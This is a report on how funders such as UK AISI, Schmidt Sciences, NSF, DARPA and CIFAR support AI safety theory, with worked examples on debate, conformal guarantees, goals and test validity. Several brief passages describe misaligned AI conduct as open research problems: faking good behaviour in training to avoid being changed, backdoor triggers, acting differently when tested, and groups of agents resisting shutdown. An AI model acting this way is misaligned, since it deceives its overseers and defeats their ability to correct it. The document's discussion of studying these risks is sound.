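Suppose the employer knows only that ordinary work produces 100 and costs the worker 25 in effort. If the worker receives half the output, ordinary work leaves them with 50 − 25 = 25, so they will do something else only if it also leaves them with at least 25. The worker's half of the output must then be at least 25, and so must the employer's, whatever else the worker can do. Giving the worker 40 per cent would guarantee the employer 22.5, and giving them 60 per cent would guarantee 23.3.

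The result assumes that nothing the worker can do would cause the employer severe harm. Suppose there is also a reckless shortcut that takes no effort. It produces 200 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses a million in the other. If the worker's pay can't fall below zero, the shortcut is worth 99 to the worker on average, who takes it. The employer's expected result is

0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000,000 = −9,901

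An AI might well have such shortcuts, including some that its developers haven't thought of. UK AISI therefore asks for the best arrangement when making harm less likely also makes the AI less useful. If a restriction removed the shortcut but cut the output of ordinary work from 100 to 60, the best guarantee would fall from 25 to about 7.5, with the worker getting about 65 per cent of the output. Whether the restriction is worth it depends on how likely a harmful shortcut is, which the employer doesn't know.

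UK AISI suggests robust mechanism design as a tool for this problem. This branch of economics studies rules that work even when the designer knows little about the other parties. Bergemann and Morris helped develop it before they won an Alignment Project grant. An AI has no wages, so the designer chooses a training environment instead of a contract. The comparison is imperfect because training can change the AI's preferences, while a contract normally leaves the worker's unchanged. An AI that understood this might behave well during training to avoid being changed, and UK AISI asks how such awareness would affect debate.

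### The gap between average and worst-case guarantees

Suppose a training method guarantees an error rate of 0.001, which allows 1,000 failures over a million actions. Suppose also that 1,000 of those actions are critical, such as setting the dose of a dangerous drug. If the errors fall at random, about one of them will hit a critical action. If an adversary can choose where they fall, all 1,000 can hit critical actions without changing the error rate. The adversary might be an outsider who has found a phrase that makes the model misbehave. It might also be the model itself, if it has learned to behave well except when a failure would advance its own goals.

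Closing the gap by lowering the error rate takes a lot of resources. To keep the chance of any failure in a million independent actions below 1 per cent, the rate would have to be about one in 100 million. Showing this would take about 300 million tests without a failure, by the statistical rule of three. Those tests would still provide little evidence about inputs that an attacker chose because they are rare.

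Checking everything twice seems to take less work, but as with the three witnesses, how much it helps depends on whether the errors are independent. If two checkers each independently miss one error in a thousand, both will miss about one in a million. But two copies of the same model may well miss the same errors, in which case the second check adds almost nothing.

Prover-estimator debate guarantees accuracy only on average across questions. In one form of the result, if both sides play well enough, the prover correctly answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions drawn from a fixed distribution. Guaranteeing an error rate below 0.001 would require an ε of 0.0002. In a debate with ten levels and ρ at 1.5, this version of the theorem would then require each of its two main assumptions to hold on all but about 2 questions in a million, so the assumptions would have to fail far less often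 than the prover is allowed to.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl and colleagues (2025) describe how debate might support an argument that a whole AI system is safe. They limit the argument to low-stakes settings, where it would take many bad actions to do unacceptable damage. Developers would keep training the system while people used it, so that it learned from its mistakes and the error rate stayed low. This doesn't work where a single mistake could be catastrophic, because the correction would come too late. A system that had only pretended to be aligned during training could also wait for such a situation before misbehaving. They suggest that early advanced systems could still do alignment research under careful conditions, if people can keep the stakes low enough.

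UK AISI asks several questions about the remaining errors. One is whether the same kind of training could work on actions a system proposes, before it carries them out. This would let people stop a disastrous action, provided they recognised it as disastrous. Another is whether a model could decline risky questions without depriving its overseers of the examples they most need to learn from. A third is how much harm an attacker with a given amount of influence could cause, since a thousand typing errors in hospital notes matter less than one prescription for a hundred times the right dose.

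Work on backdoors addresses the worst case more directly. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model misbehave when given a particular trigger, and it may be impossible to detect before then. In 2025, Goldwasser and colleagues published formal definitions of a defence against backdoors, and UK AISI asks researchers to improve these definitions. A related open problem is to find a natural class of functions that can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently from examples. If defending a model were always as hard as learning its task from scratch, the defence would be of little practical use.

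Theorists have so far done more to clarify the gap than to close it. The other debate results hold for every question, but they require either unlimited computing power or a complete written argument. Prover-estimator debate avoids both requirements by giving up the worst-case guarantee. Brown-Cohen and colleagues believe that giving it up is necessary, but the July 2026 version of their paper leaves open how to make that idea precise.

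Resolution is looking for asymptotic guarantees, which show that the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level as training and data increase. Such guarantees exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution doesn't expect to prove them for neural networks, and plans instead to assume that training behaves in certain ways and prove what follows.

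## What Schmidt Sciences funds under AI safety science

Schmidt Sciences puts most of its safety money into studying how large AI models behave, and it is most interested in theory that can help with that. Besides backing the Alignment Project, it has run three grant rounds of its own and joined partners in a fourth.

| Round | Money | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Science, first cohort | $10 million in total | 27 |
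| Inference-time compute, 2025 | Up to $500,000 each, for 12 to 18 months | 20 |
| Science of Trustworthy AI, 2026 | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million and more, for one to three years | None listed by mid-November 2026 |
| Multi-agent safety, 2026, with partners | Up to $10 million in total, for one to two years | None listed by mid-November 2026 |

### From benchmarks to misalignment

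The programme began with the problem of how to test language models. Developers compared them on benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, but few benchmarks had a clear scientific basis and new models soon outgrew them. Schmidt Sciences' *SAFE-AI* (2024), the draft agenda for the first round, called for principles that would keep tests useful as models changed. The charity was also interested in formal assurance, but noted that researchers could so far guarantee only simple properties.

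Its example was a 2019 theorem by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues, among them Zico Kolter, who later won a grant in the first cohort. Their method adds random noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning answer has a probability of at least p (above one half), then no change to the input smaller than

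σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9 the protected distance is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. This works well for pictures, where a small distance usually means a change that nobody would notice. In a sentence, adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning.

Schmidt Sciences welcomed more work of this kind but ruled out conventional formal verification. It doubted that anyone could yet prove interesting safety properties of the largest language models that way, and ARIA was already planning to fund the subject. But ARIA had opened its only theory call five months earlier, so a theorist who turned to ARIA instead had probably missed it. The agenda also excluded catastrophic risk, including AI systems that copy themselves or acquire resources.

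Schmidt Sciences announced its first cohort of AI safety science grantees on 11 February 2025. The average award was about $370,000 (roughly £280,000), and grantees also got computing resources from the Center for AI Safety and access to OpenAI's models.

The next round opened a month later and concerned inference-time compute, the computation a model does while working out an answer. Schmidt Sciences' *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025) listed theoretical analyses among acceptable results but excluded "broad alignment theory" unrelated to inference-time compute. One grantee, Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington, received $300,000 to study motivated reasoning in language models, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026). If that grant was typical, the 20 projects cost about $6 million, below the $10 million ceiling.

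By 2026 the programme had been renamed the Science of Trustworthy AI, offered much larger awards, and focused on misalignment. The new list of excluded topics no longer includes formal verification or alignment theory, so the written rules let theorists propose more than before. Applications closed on 17 May and decisions were due in summer. In mid-November, the news listed by Schmidt Sciences included 28 fellowships in another AI programme and $10 million for AI in the humanities, but no awards from this call. It may have told the winners privately.

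### Theory in the first two cohorts

About five of the first 47 projects in Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* appear from their titles to be largely theoretical. They concern conformal safety assurance, dynamic games, software verification, formal defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that an AI reads), and the fundamental limits of inference-time compute. The programme page lists no results for them, so the examples below show what the methods can do in general and may differ from the grantees' work.

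Conformal methods turn a score of unknown quality into a guarantee. Suppose a filter gives every answer from a language model a risk score, and reviewers have collected 199 answers that they judged harmful. The developer sorts those answers by score and blocks any new answer that scores at least as high as the tenth lowest. If the next harmful answer comes from the same source as the 199, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls below the threshold is therefore at most

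10 / (199 + 1) = 5 per cent

This guarantee holds however bad the filter is, though a useless filter would also block most harmless answers. The guarantee is an average over the samples that reviewers might have collected, and it assumes that the new answer comes from the same source as the old ones. An attacker who invents a new style of request breaks that assumption, so the guarantee doesn't cover the situations that most worry Schmidt Sciences in its 2026 agenda.

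A dynamic game is a game over many rounds in which each move changes the situation for the next. Suppose two software agents share an account that must not fall below zero. In each round, the first agent can pay in up to 2, and then the second can withdraw up to 3. If the first always pays in 2, the balance falls by at most 1 a round, so a starting balance of 5 is safe for five rounds. If the first instead pays in only when the balance is below 2, the account stays safe with a partner that withdraws 1 a round, but a partner that withdraws 3 takes the balance from 5 to 2 to −1. Testing the first agent only with the milder partner would not reveal this failure.

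Granted AI, a grants website, lists the researchers apparently in the same order as the project titles. If so, the dynamic-games project belongs to Aditi Raghunathan, Aviral Kumar and Andrea Bajcsy at Carnegie Mellon University, and the software verification project belongs to Evan Miyazono and Alexandre Rademaker at Atlas Computing. The agenda excludes formal verification, which seems to conflict with the second award, but the exclusion probably applied to proofs about language models themselves, not ordinary software.

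Majority voting shows a simple limit on inference-time compute. Suppose a model answers the same yes-or-no question several times and takes the most common answer. If each independent attempt is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 35 per cent of the time with three attempts and about 2 per cent with 101, so extra compute makes the model more consistently wrong. A safety check that relies on the same kind of vote would have the same problem.

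### What Schmidt Sciences means by a goal

*The Science of Trustworthy AI*, Schmidt Sciences' agenda for its 2026 call, has three aims: to characterise and forecast misalignment, to develop measurements and interventions that generalise, and to oversee systems with superhuman abilities and address the risks from many systems interacting. The first aim comes closest to agent theory. It concerns models that learn "effective goals" that fail under distribution shift, when a model faces a different kind of situation.

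A system's goal here means "what it reliably steers toward across contexts", as revealed by its behaviour under pressure or in new situations. The definition doesn't specify a mechanism. The model might represent its target and plan how to reach it, or it might follow rules of thumb, complete a familiar pattern or play a role that its prompt suggests. Schmidt Sciences wants researchers to distinguish these mechanisms, and to find out when the word "goal" helps them predict behaviour efficiently and when they should drop it.

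In a hypothetical example, developers want a tutoring model to be helpful, so they train it on students' approval. Helpfulness and approval call for the same reply 998 times in 1,000 in ordinary lessons, but they always call for different replies when a student angrily insists on a wrong answer. If the model's goal, whichever it is, predicts its reply 90 per cent of the time in these conflicts, each reply shifts the odds between the two goals by a factor of nine. Three replies that all favour approval would make it 729 times as likely as helpfulness to be the model's goal, if the two were equally likely at the start. It would take about 1,500 replies in ordinary lessons to get three such conflicts.

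A third possibility is that the model seeks approval when its prompt describes it as a friendly tutor and accuracy when the prompt describes it as an examiner. This would complicate the test because the model would have no single goal across contexts, and describing it by its roles would predict its behaviour better than either goal.

The agenda's description of goals as "failing" under distribution shift is a little awkward. If a goal is whatever a system keeps steering towards under such a shift, the failure is a mismatch between that goal and what people intended. The tutor was pursuing approval all along, and the angry students revealed this.

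Such a mismatch can arise in two ways. With misspecification, the developers reward the wrong thing, such as approval. With underspecification, they reward the right thing, but several solutions satisfy it in training, just as rules f and g both fit the same four examples. The model then learns a solution the developers didn't want. The two problems often occur together.

This account is close to the view in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that a goal is a description that fits. It differs by taking the mechanism into account, since two models that have behaved alike so far may behave differently later if one plans and the other follows rules of thumb. It is further from *A Matter of Time*, because a chess program has an effective goal without doing anything to sustain itself.

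A general theory of goals would have to answer questions that the agenda leaves to the experimenter, including how many contexts count as "across contexts", how reliable "reliably" is, and whether behaviour can identify a goal at all. Doubling every payoff leaves an agent's best action unchanged, and if all outcomes are worth the same, every action is optimal. Observers therefore can't recover a unique goal from behaviour alone, even with unlimited data, unless they add assumptions. Schmidt Sciences needs only predictions good enough to act on, not a unique goal. It also starts from existing models, while a general theory would cover agents that nobody has built.

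A theorist could still contribute to this aim by defining a measure of misalignment and proving bounds on it, or by working out which set of new situations would be enough to distinguish two goals that agree in training. Schmidt Sciences also asks which theoretical predictions about inductive biases hold in practice, a question that suits singular learning theory because it already makes such predictions. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that any agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its world. Schmidt Sciences cites this theorem in asking when models reason about causes, and whether a richer world model makes an AI more robust or just better at getting around its constraints.

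Schmidt Sciences wants evidence that distinguishes a misplaced goal from error or confusion, and early measurements that predict later failures in realistic conditions. A theorem about which goals can be distinguished would help with the first, and would count for more if the proposal also included a test on a frontier model.

### Tests that survive being gamed

The second aim is to measure safety and then improve it. Schmidt Sciences wants tests that measure the property they are supposed to measure (construct validity) and whose results predict behaviour in use (predictive validity). The tests should also stay informative when somebody is trying to pass them.

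Suppose an unsafe model has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck. A developer who tries 20 independent versions and reports the best has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one pass:

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

An evaluator who knows about all 20 attempts can make the test stricter, so that an unsafe model has only a 0.25 per cent chance of passing each one. That brings the chance of at least one lucky pass back to about 5 per cent. If the developer can hide failed attempts, the evaluator doesn't know how strict to be. The problem is therefore partly economic. Schmidt Sciences asks how tests can allow for developers, evaluators and models having different information, and when developers or models would have a reason to reveal abilities that nobody has noticed. A mechanism designer could propose rules under which developers gain nothing by hiding results. The agenda also lists failures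 too rare to appear in any practical test, which a statistician could work on.

A model may recognise a test and behave differently, and rules for developers don't solve that problem. Schmidt Sciences therefore also asks what evidence would justify relying on a tool such as a lie detector for AI when deciding whether to release a model, and what evidence would show that the tool isn't reliable enough. The call lists a benchmark or tool without a credible argument for its validity among the common reasons for rejection.

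The same aim applies to interventions, which should change what models learn, "not merely what they say". More training on angry students might teach the tutor to correct those students but still seek approval everywhere else. Good results on similar lessons wouldn't rule this out. Researchers would need to show that the model also avoided flattery in an area it had never trained on, such as medical advice, or find a change in the internal features that drive its replies.

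Another question, which might interest corrigibility theorists, is how models can represent uncertainty about values and act well under it. The off-switch game assumes an agent that already has this uncertainty. Schmidt Sciences asks how to produce it in a trained model and whether it persists under distribution shift.

### Overseeing systems that are better than their overseers

Schmidt Sciences states its preference for empirical work most openly in its third aim, amplified oversight (also called scalable oversight). It observes that most work on the subject has been theoretical. It thinks models are now capable enough to test these ideas properly, and it wants to learn when schemes such as debate succeed or fail in practice. In the call, it also considers grouping projects under this aim to speed up empirical progress.

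Still, two of Schmidt Sciences' questions are ones that UK AISI's complexity theorists might ask: which problems are hard to solve but easy to verify, and which properties of a stronger model a weaker overseer can verify or bound, including in the worst case. A theorist could also study judges whose errors are correlated, which pose the same difficulty as dependent evidence in prover-estimator debate.

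Schmidt Sciences emphasizes empirical work, but it also requires that oversight during deployment be able to scale indefinitely as the gap between the AI and its overseers grows. Experiments can test oversight only across gaps that researchers can create today, for instance by having a small model judge a large one. Even if debate works for all of those gaps, arguing that it will work for larger ones takes a theory, and a theory that experiments have already tested would probably be the most persuasive. A proposal that combined the debate theorems with a larger version of Guan and Hou's failed training experiment would therefore fit the aim better than another theorem alone.

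The format of the call also favours large teams. Schmidt Sciences prefers collaborations between several labs and is most interested in proposals above $1 million. It offers computing and software engineers, which most theorists don't need. It asks applicants to describe concrete "activities, experiments, analyses, and baselines", and to state what the field would learn if the project failed. The last is hard for someone trying to prove a theorem, because a failed attempt may show only that the proof was difficult. A theorist could meet this requirement by choosing a question where a counterexample would also be useful. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), it funds even longer projects through one-year gifts, and renewal depends on progress.

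### Many agents with many owners

The third aim also covers groups of AI systems, and a separate call in 2026 offered up to $10 million for research on them. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced the call on 11 June on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, ARIA, Google.org (Google's philanthropic arm) and the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems can cooperate. Schmidt Sciences runs the call. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, projects get up to $300,000 in the first tier and $300,000 to $1 million in the second. Applications closed on 8 August, and decisions were due in autumn.

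The central question is how to keep people safe when millions of agents, built and deployed by different actors, interact. Schmidt Sciences' agenda for the call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, divides this question into four parts: realistic testbeds, the science of agent networks, the infrastructure agents use to identify and trust one another, and oversight and control. Testbeds come first because the funders think progress on the other three is hard to judge without them.

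The most theoretical topic is collective agency. A group of agents might pursue something that none of its members pursues alone. The funders want formal definitions of such a group and of its "goals" and abilities that researchers can apply in realistic settings. They criticize some existing definitions for requiring infeasibly many observations and interventions. For example, if a definition required researchers to remove every possible combination of agents and watch what the rest did, a group of 20 would take about a million runs, and a group of 100 would take more than 10^30.

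A definition that passed this test would contribute to agent theory, because it would have to cover what makes something an agent when its parts are agents too. There is also a practical reason to want one. Schmidt Sciences' agenda lists coordination to resist shutdown as a dangerous collective behaviour, and a group might do this even if each member, tested alone, accepted being switched off.

The agenda also draws on game theory. It invites research on using mechanism design, and information design in the style of Bergemann and Morris, to encourage cooperation or prevent collusion. Under "commitments", it cites Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 work on agents that delegate their decisions to programs that others can inspect. The standard illustration is a game in which two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing.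 In a single round, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

Now suppose each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it moves. One such program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both earn 3. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1. Neither has a reason to switch, so cooperation is stable without a court or a second round.

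Software agents can let others inspect their code, which people can't do with their intentions, so the result seems well suited to them. But it is fragile, because one extra space in the code makes the two programs different and both players defect. An agent based on a language model is even harder to check, since its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, a prompt and whatever it has stored in memory. The funders are interested in sub-agents "whose code or other properties can be checked", which are one way to avoid this problem because the part that makes the commitment could be small.

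A theorist couldn't win a grant for the two-player result alone. Schmidt Sciences excludes "toy systems", including simple repeated games and auctions, unless the proposal has a concrete and credible method for extending the results to agents that use language, tools and persistent memory in realistic environments. It also excludes purely conceptual or philosophical work with no technical element or plausible path to implementation, work on the safety of a single agent, and solutions that depend on one overseer in charge of every agent. This last exclusion rules out some of the easier mechanism design.

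The call therefore invites more game theory than Schmidt Sciences' own rounds, but mostly from people who will also test it on current models. Asking for such tests is sensible for research on infrastructure that companies are already building. It is harder to defend for research on collective agency, where the problem is the lack of a workable definition, and developing a good one might take longer than the two years allowed.

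## Research programmes in the United States, Canada and elsewhere

Schmidt Sciences prefers theoretical work that includes tests on real models. Two American government programmes require testing. A third programme, in Canada, is less strict about methods but has spent most of its early money on applied work.

| Funder | Programme | Money | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Science Foundation (NSF) | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million planned over two years | Closed to applicants, with some grants still running |
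| US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) | Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) | Total unclear; one testing contract is worth $3.7 million | Running |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Research programme at CIFAR | C$27 million | Some grants running |

### End-to-end safety at the National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in February 2023 with Open Philanthropy and its close partner foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million, a quarter of the planned $20 million if that total included its gift. Under the rules in NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), these donors had less influence than the Alignment Project's backers. They could observe the review and read anonymous reviews, but NSF chose the winners, usually with advice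 from three to ten outside experts. The donors' employees couldn't join a proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

NSF wanted general theories and design methods for systems with at least one component that learns from data. It asked for evidence of end-to-end safety, meaning the safety of the whole system in the conditions where people will use it. NSF thought it might be impossible to prove a learned component safe for every possible input, so researchers could instead offer a guarantee for realistic but pessimistic conditions, as long as they stated those conditions.

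Take a delivery robot that moves at 2 metres per second and brakes when its learned vision system puts an obstacle 3 metres away. In clear weather the vision system is wrong by at most 0.5 metres. The robot travels 0.4 metres before the brakes respond and another 2 metres while stopping, so the smallest possible gap is

3 − 0.5 − 0.4 − 2 = 0.1

metres, and the robot always stops in time. If fog raises the vision error to 1 metre, the same sum gives −0.4 and the robot can hit the obstacle. Testing the brakes alone wouldn't reveal this, and neither would a proof about the vision system alone, because the gap depends on both.

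A proposal about this robot would have needed four sections describing the components, explaining the safety property in plain language, stating the assumptions (such as no fog) and a method for checking the property, and setting out a plan to validate the result. NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked any of these sections. Grants above $800,000 also had to include an experiment on an actual learning-enabled system. NSF accepted mathematical proof as evidence of safety, but researchers still had to validate it. That rule is sensible for the robot, because the proof depends on the 0.5-metre figure being accurate.

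In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, or just under $1 million each. At least five concern robots, vehicles, power systems or other autonomous machines. For example, a team at Illinois and South Carolina is extending the simplex design, which includes a backup controller, to systems that adapt to unexpected changes and unknown obstacles. The most clearly theoretical project, Harvard's "A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety", aims to use checks and fail-safes to provide mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will behave as intended.

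NSF's call came close to agent theory in one phrase, which listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the silent failures that developers must prevent. But none of the 11 project summaries mentions studying what an objective is or how a system comes to have one.

In February 2025 the grantees met other safety researchers at a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania. Most grantees came from control theory, formal methods or the study of software-controlled machines, according to the workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025). Alur and colleagues argue for a broader programme, with more learning theorists, developers of large models and people who study how humans use AI. They also argue that safety is a good subject for public funding because companies find it hard to make money from it.

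They also compare worst-case proofs, which are hard to scale, with probabilistic guarantees, which engineers struggle to combine with conventional proofs about the rest of the software.

NSF has since archived the programme, but some grants continue. CPS-VO, a website for researchers in the field, lists one that runs until September 2027. It funds work on testing and repairing self-driving car software in near-collisions.

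The nearest thing to a successor to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems is AI Forge, which NSF and DARPA presented in June 2026. It follows the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability (understanding how models work), control and resistance to attack. DARPA drew the research challenges partly from a January workshop with eight frontier AI companies (DARPA, 2026). One of AI Forge's three subjects is securing systems against adversaries, which the earlier programme had excluded.

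The control strand could fund some theory. Its goals are "strong, verifiable evidence" that a model's behaviour stays within bounds, and groundwork for human control of more capable systems. In late August 2026, however, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions but no open challenges or active projects, so it was not yet clear how much theory the programme would fund.

### Predicting what a model can do

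In June 2024 DARPA, which had earlier funded the verified helicopter software, opened AIQ, a programme to predict how a generative model will perform on questions nobody has tried. Developers test models with quizzes, as they would test people, but a model may answer a slightly reworded question quite differently. Patrick Shafto, the programme's manager at its launch, said that mathematical foundations, along with better measurement, might make guarantees possible (DARPA, 2024).

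According to DARPA, badly chosen scores led researchers to think that some abilities appeared suddenly as models grew. Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit answer, and its chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent. If the digits are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.1 to 11 to 60 per cent. A tester who marks only whole answers would see the ability appear suddenly.

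In its 2024 call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, DARPA asks for theory at three levels. At the first level, theorists use a model's results on some specific problems to predict its results on others. DARPA's target is for these predictions to fall within 5 per cent of the value that testers then measure.

Here is what such a guarantee could look like. Let f(x) be the probability that a model answers correctly when somebody words a question as x, and let d(x, y) be the share of words that differ between two wordings of the same length. Suppose a theorist has proved that

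|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ 0.5 × d(x, y)

This property is called Lipschitz continuity, and it is one of the tools DARPA suggested. If f(x) is 0.90 and a new wording changes 8 per cent of the words, the model's success rate on the new wording must be between 0.86 and 0.94. A prediction of 0.90, made without testing the new wording, is therefore wrong by at most 0.04. In the worst case, that is 4.7 per cent of the true rate, just inside the target.

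Testers have to estimate the 0.90, and after 1,000 tries they could easily be wrong by 0.02, which is enough to miss the target. They would need about 42,000 tries to keep the total error within 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

The factor of 0.5 is the bigger problem. If changing one word in 25 can cut the success rate from 0.90 to 0.40, the factor must be at least 12.5. The theorem would then allow any success rate for a wording that changes 8 per cent of the words. Counting changed words is therefore probably a poor measure of distance, and much of the theorist's work would be to find a measure under which similar questions get similar results.

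At the second level, theorists study classes of problems and how skills combine. Suppose a model reads 90 per cent of word problems correctly, does the arithmetic correctly in 80 per cent, and needs both to get the right answer. Its success rate could be anywhere from 70 per cent, if the two kinds of failure never coincide, to 80 per cent, if every misreading comes with an arithmetic mistake. A theory of how the skills interact could narrow that range. The third level concerns the choice of model. DARPA's example is whether Llama or Phi-2, two openly available language models, would be better at logical reasoning. The agency hopes for methods that can assess a design before anyone trains it.

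All of this treats a model as a mathematical function from inputs to outputs, so theorists can work on AIQ without asking whether the model has goals. They also don't have to show that the model is good at anything, because correctly predicting that it will fail 60 per cent of the time meets the target as well as correctly predicting success.

DARPA split the work between theory teams and testing teams, and no organisation could be selected for both. It expected mathematicians, theoretical computer scientists or statisticians to lead the theory teams. These teams must turn their results into software, test it on their own data and tell the testers which assumptions their predictions depend on. The testers then check the predictions at scale. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a $3.7 million testing contract. Kitware, a software company, is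 building a toolkit to compare the theorists' predictions with the behaviour of current, full-size models, partly on deliberately difficult problems.

DARPA's AIQ programme has two phases of 18 months each. DARPA told applicants to assume a start in January 2025, but it awarded a contract to the research institute SRI International only on 15 May 2025, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025). If the first phase began then, it ended in November 2026, and the second will end in about May 2028. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026), a paper released that November on predicting test results from stored answers, credits an AIQ award.

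### Small grants and applied networks in Canada

The Canadian AI Safety Institute funds outside research through CIFAR, which also manages Canada's share of the Alignment Project. Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that, when the programme began, its directors planned to concentrate on known current and emerging risks before the possibility that AI might threaten human survival. CIFAR describes a wider scope that includes both fundamental and applied research, and both short- and long-term risks. Theoretical research is therefore eligible, but the programme doesn't depend on it as AIQ does.

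CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025 (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). Ten got C$100,000 each for one year, which could support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). The other C$1.4 million, or 58 per cent, went to two networks. One is working on AI's bias against dialects and the other on protecting courts from AI-generated material (Academica, *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*).

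Among the ten smaller projects, Bengio's looks closest to the questions in agent theory. CKPG Today's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* (2025) describes it as concerning the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions. These might include a goal that a model's developers didn't intend. The project would probably fail the strict test for agent-theoretic work even if its methods turned out to be mathematical, because its subject is language models.

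The ten grants were due to end around mid-2026. CIFAR's four Alignment Project grants, announced in February 2026, should last into 2027. Those four total C$1 million and bring the awards to C$3.4 million, about an eighth of the programme's budget.

### What each funder would do with a theorem

Suppose a mathematician proposes only to prove that agents with a certain kind of preference never interfere with their off switch. The proposal would have a fair chance under NSF's two standard criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts, but not under the criteria NSF added for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. NSF said the programme would succeed if developers could explain informally why a system was safe to use in unpredictable conditions and support the explanation with rigorous evidence. A theorem about preferences does not provide such evidence by itself.

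The mathematician would therefore have had to choose a system, such as a household robot, and propose a way to check its preferences. That may well be harder than proving the theorem, given the disagreement over whether anyone can identify a system's goals objectively. NSF would have returned a proposal without a validation plan unreviewed. A theorist could meet the requirement by joining a robotics group, and the smaller grants left more room for simulation, but the theorem would then be only part of the project.

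DARPA defines success by how well a theory predicts measurements, which excludes many correct theorems about learning. One standard result limits the gap between a model's error rate in training and its error rate on new examples from the same source. If a training method can choose among N possible models and uses n examples, the gap is very likely to be at most about

√(ln N / 2n)

A network with a million internal numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has 2^16,000,000 possible settings. With a million examples, the formula limits the gap between the two error rates to 235 percentage points. The theorem is true but useless here, because the gap can never exceed 100 points. Getting the limit down to 5 points would take about 2.2 billion examples, even though a network with a million numbers is tiny by current standards.

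The off-switch theorem would be a weak candidate for DARPA funding for a different reason: AIQ is about what models can do, and the theorem doesn't predict a test score. An impossibility result might be a stronger candidate, because DARPA measures its theory teams' progress partly by how precisely they describe the limits of generalisation. A proof that certain tests can't predict certain abilities could therefore count, provided that the testers could look for the effect in real models. DARPA is also the only one of the three funders that set up a testing operation to work with its mathematicians. Its theorists have to produce something testable but don't have to run the largest tests themselves.

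Canada's definition is the loosest. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* lists the aims of its CIFAR funding, which include safety knowledge that policy makers can use and skilled researchers who stay in the field. If the mathematician hired a postdoctoral researcher and they failed to prove the theorem, the grant could still meet the second aim. The first is harder to meet with pure mathematics. A regulator considering whether to require off switches might want to know that some agents have a reason to disable them, but somebody would have to explain the result and say which real systems it might apply to. A year is also a short time to prove a difficult theorem and then explain how it applies.

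Safety institutes also differ from one another. UK AISI accepted papers as results, so the off-switch proposal could have gone to the Alignment Project's reviewers unchanged, though it would still have had to meet their actionability test.

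## The conditions attached to the money

Of the three main funders, ARIA and UK AISI reimburse grantees for money they have already spent, while Schmidt Sciences provides funding one year at a time. ARIA expected to use its standard contract for basic research, the *Basic Research Grant Funding Letter* (2023), for its theory grants. The Alignment Project has no single contract. DSIT has published an example of its own agreement, but other backers may use different terms.

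| | ARIA theory call, 2024 | Alignment Project, 2025 | Schmidt Sciences call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations of any kind, with an extra test for those outside the UK | Researchers employed by a university, non-profit or company in any country | Universities, institutes and non-profits in any country; companies only as partners |
| Length | About a year, then a fresh proposal for a second | 4 to 6 months if UK AISI pays directly; 6 to 24 months for the fund in general | One to three years |
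| Payment | Quarterly in arrears, on evidence of costs | Monthly in arrears, with reports on milestones | One gift or grant a year |
| Overheads | Full economic cost for universities; for others, 25% of labour and 5% of external costs, or a calculated rate | 20% of labour, or a calculated rate | At most 10% of the award |
| Ownership and publication | Grantee owns the results, licenses them openly and reports them within 18 months of the end | Grantee owns the results and licenses them to the funder; publication rules vary by backer | Depends on the gift letter or grant agreement |
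| Reporting | Quarterly reports and meetings, and a survey of peers twice a year | Usually monthly calls, then a final report | Yearly narrative and financial report |
| If the research question changes | Needs ARIA's written agreement | Formal review if the team can't complete the project | Later years depend on progress towards the proposal's goals |

### Who can hold a grant

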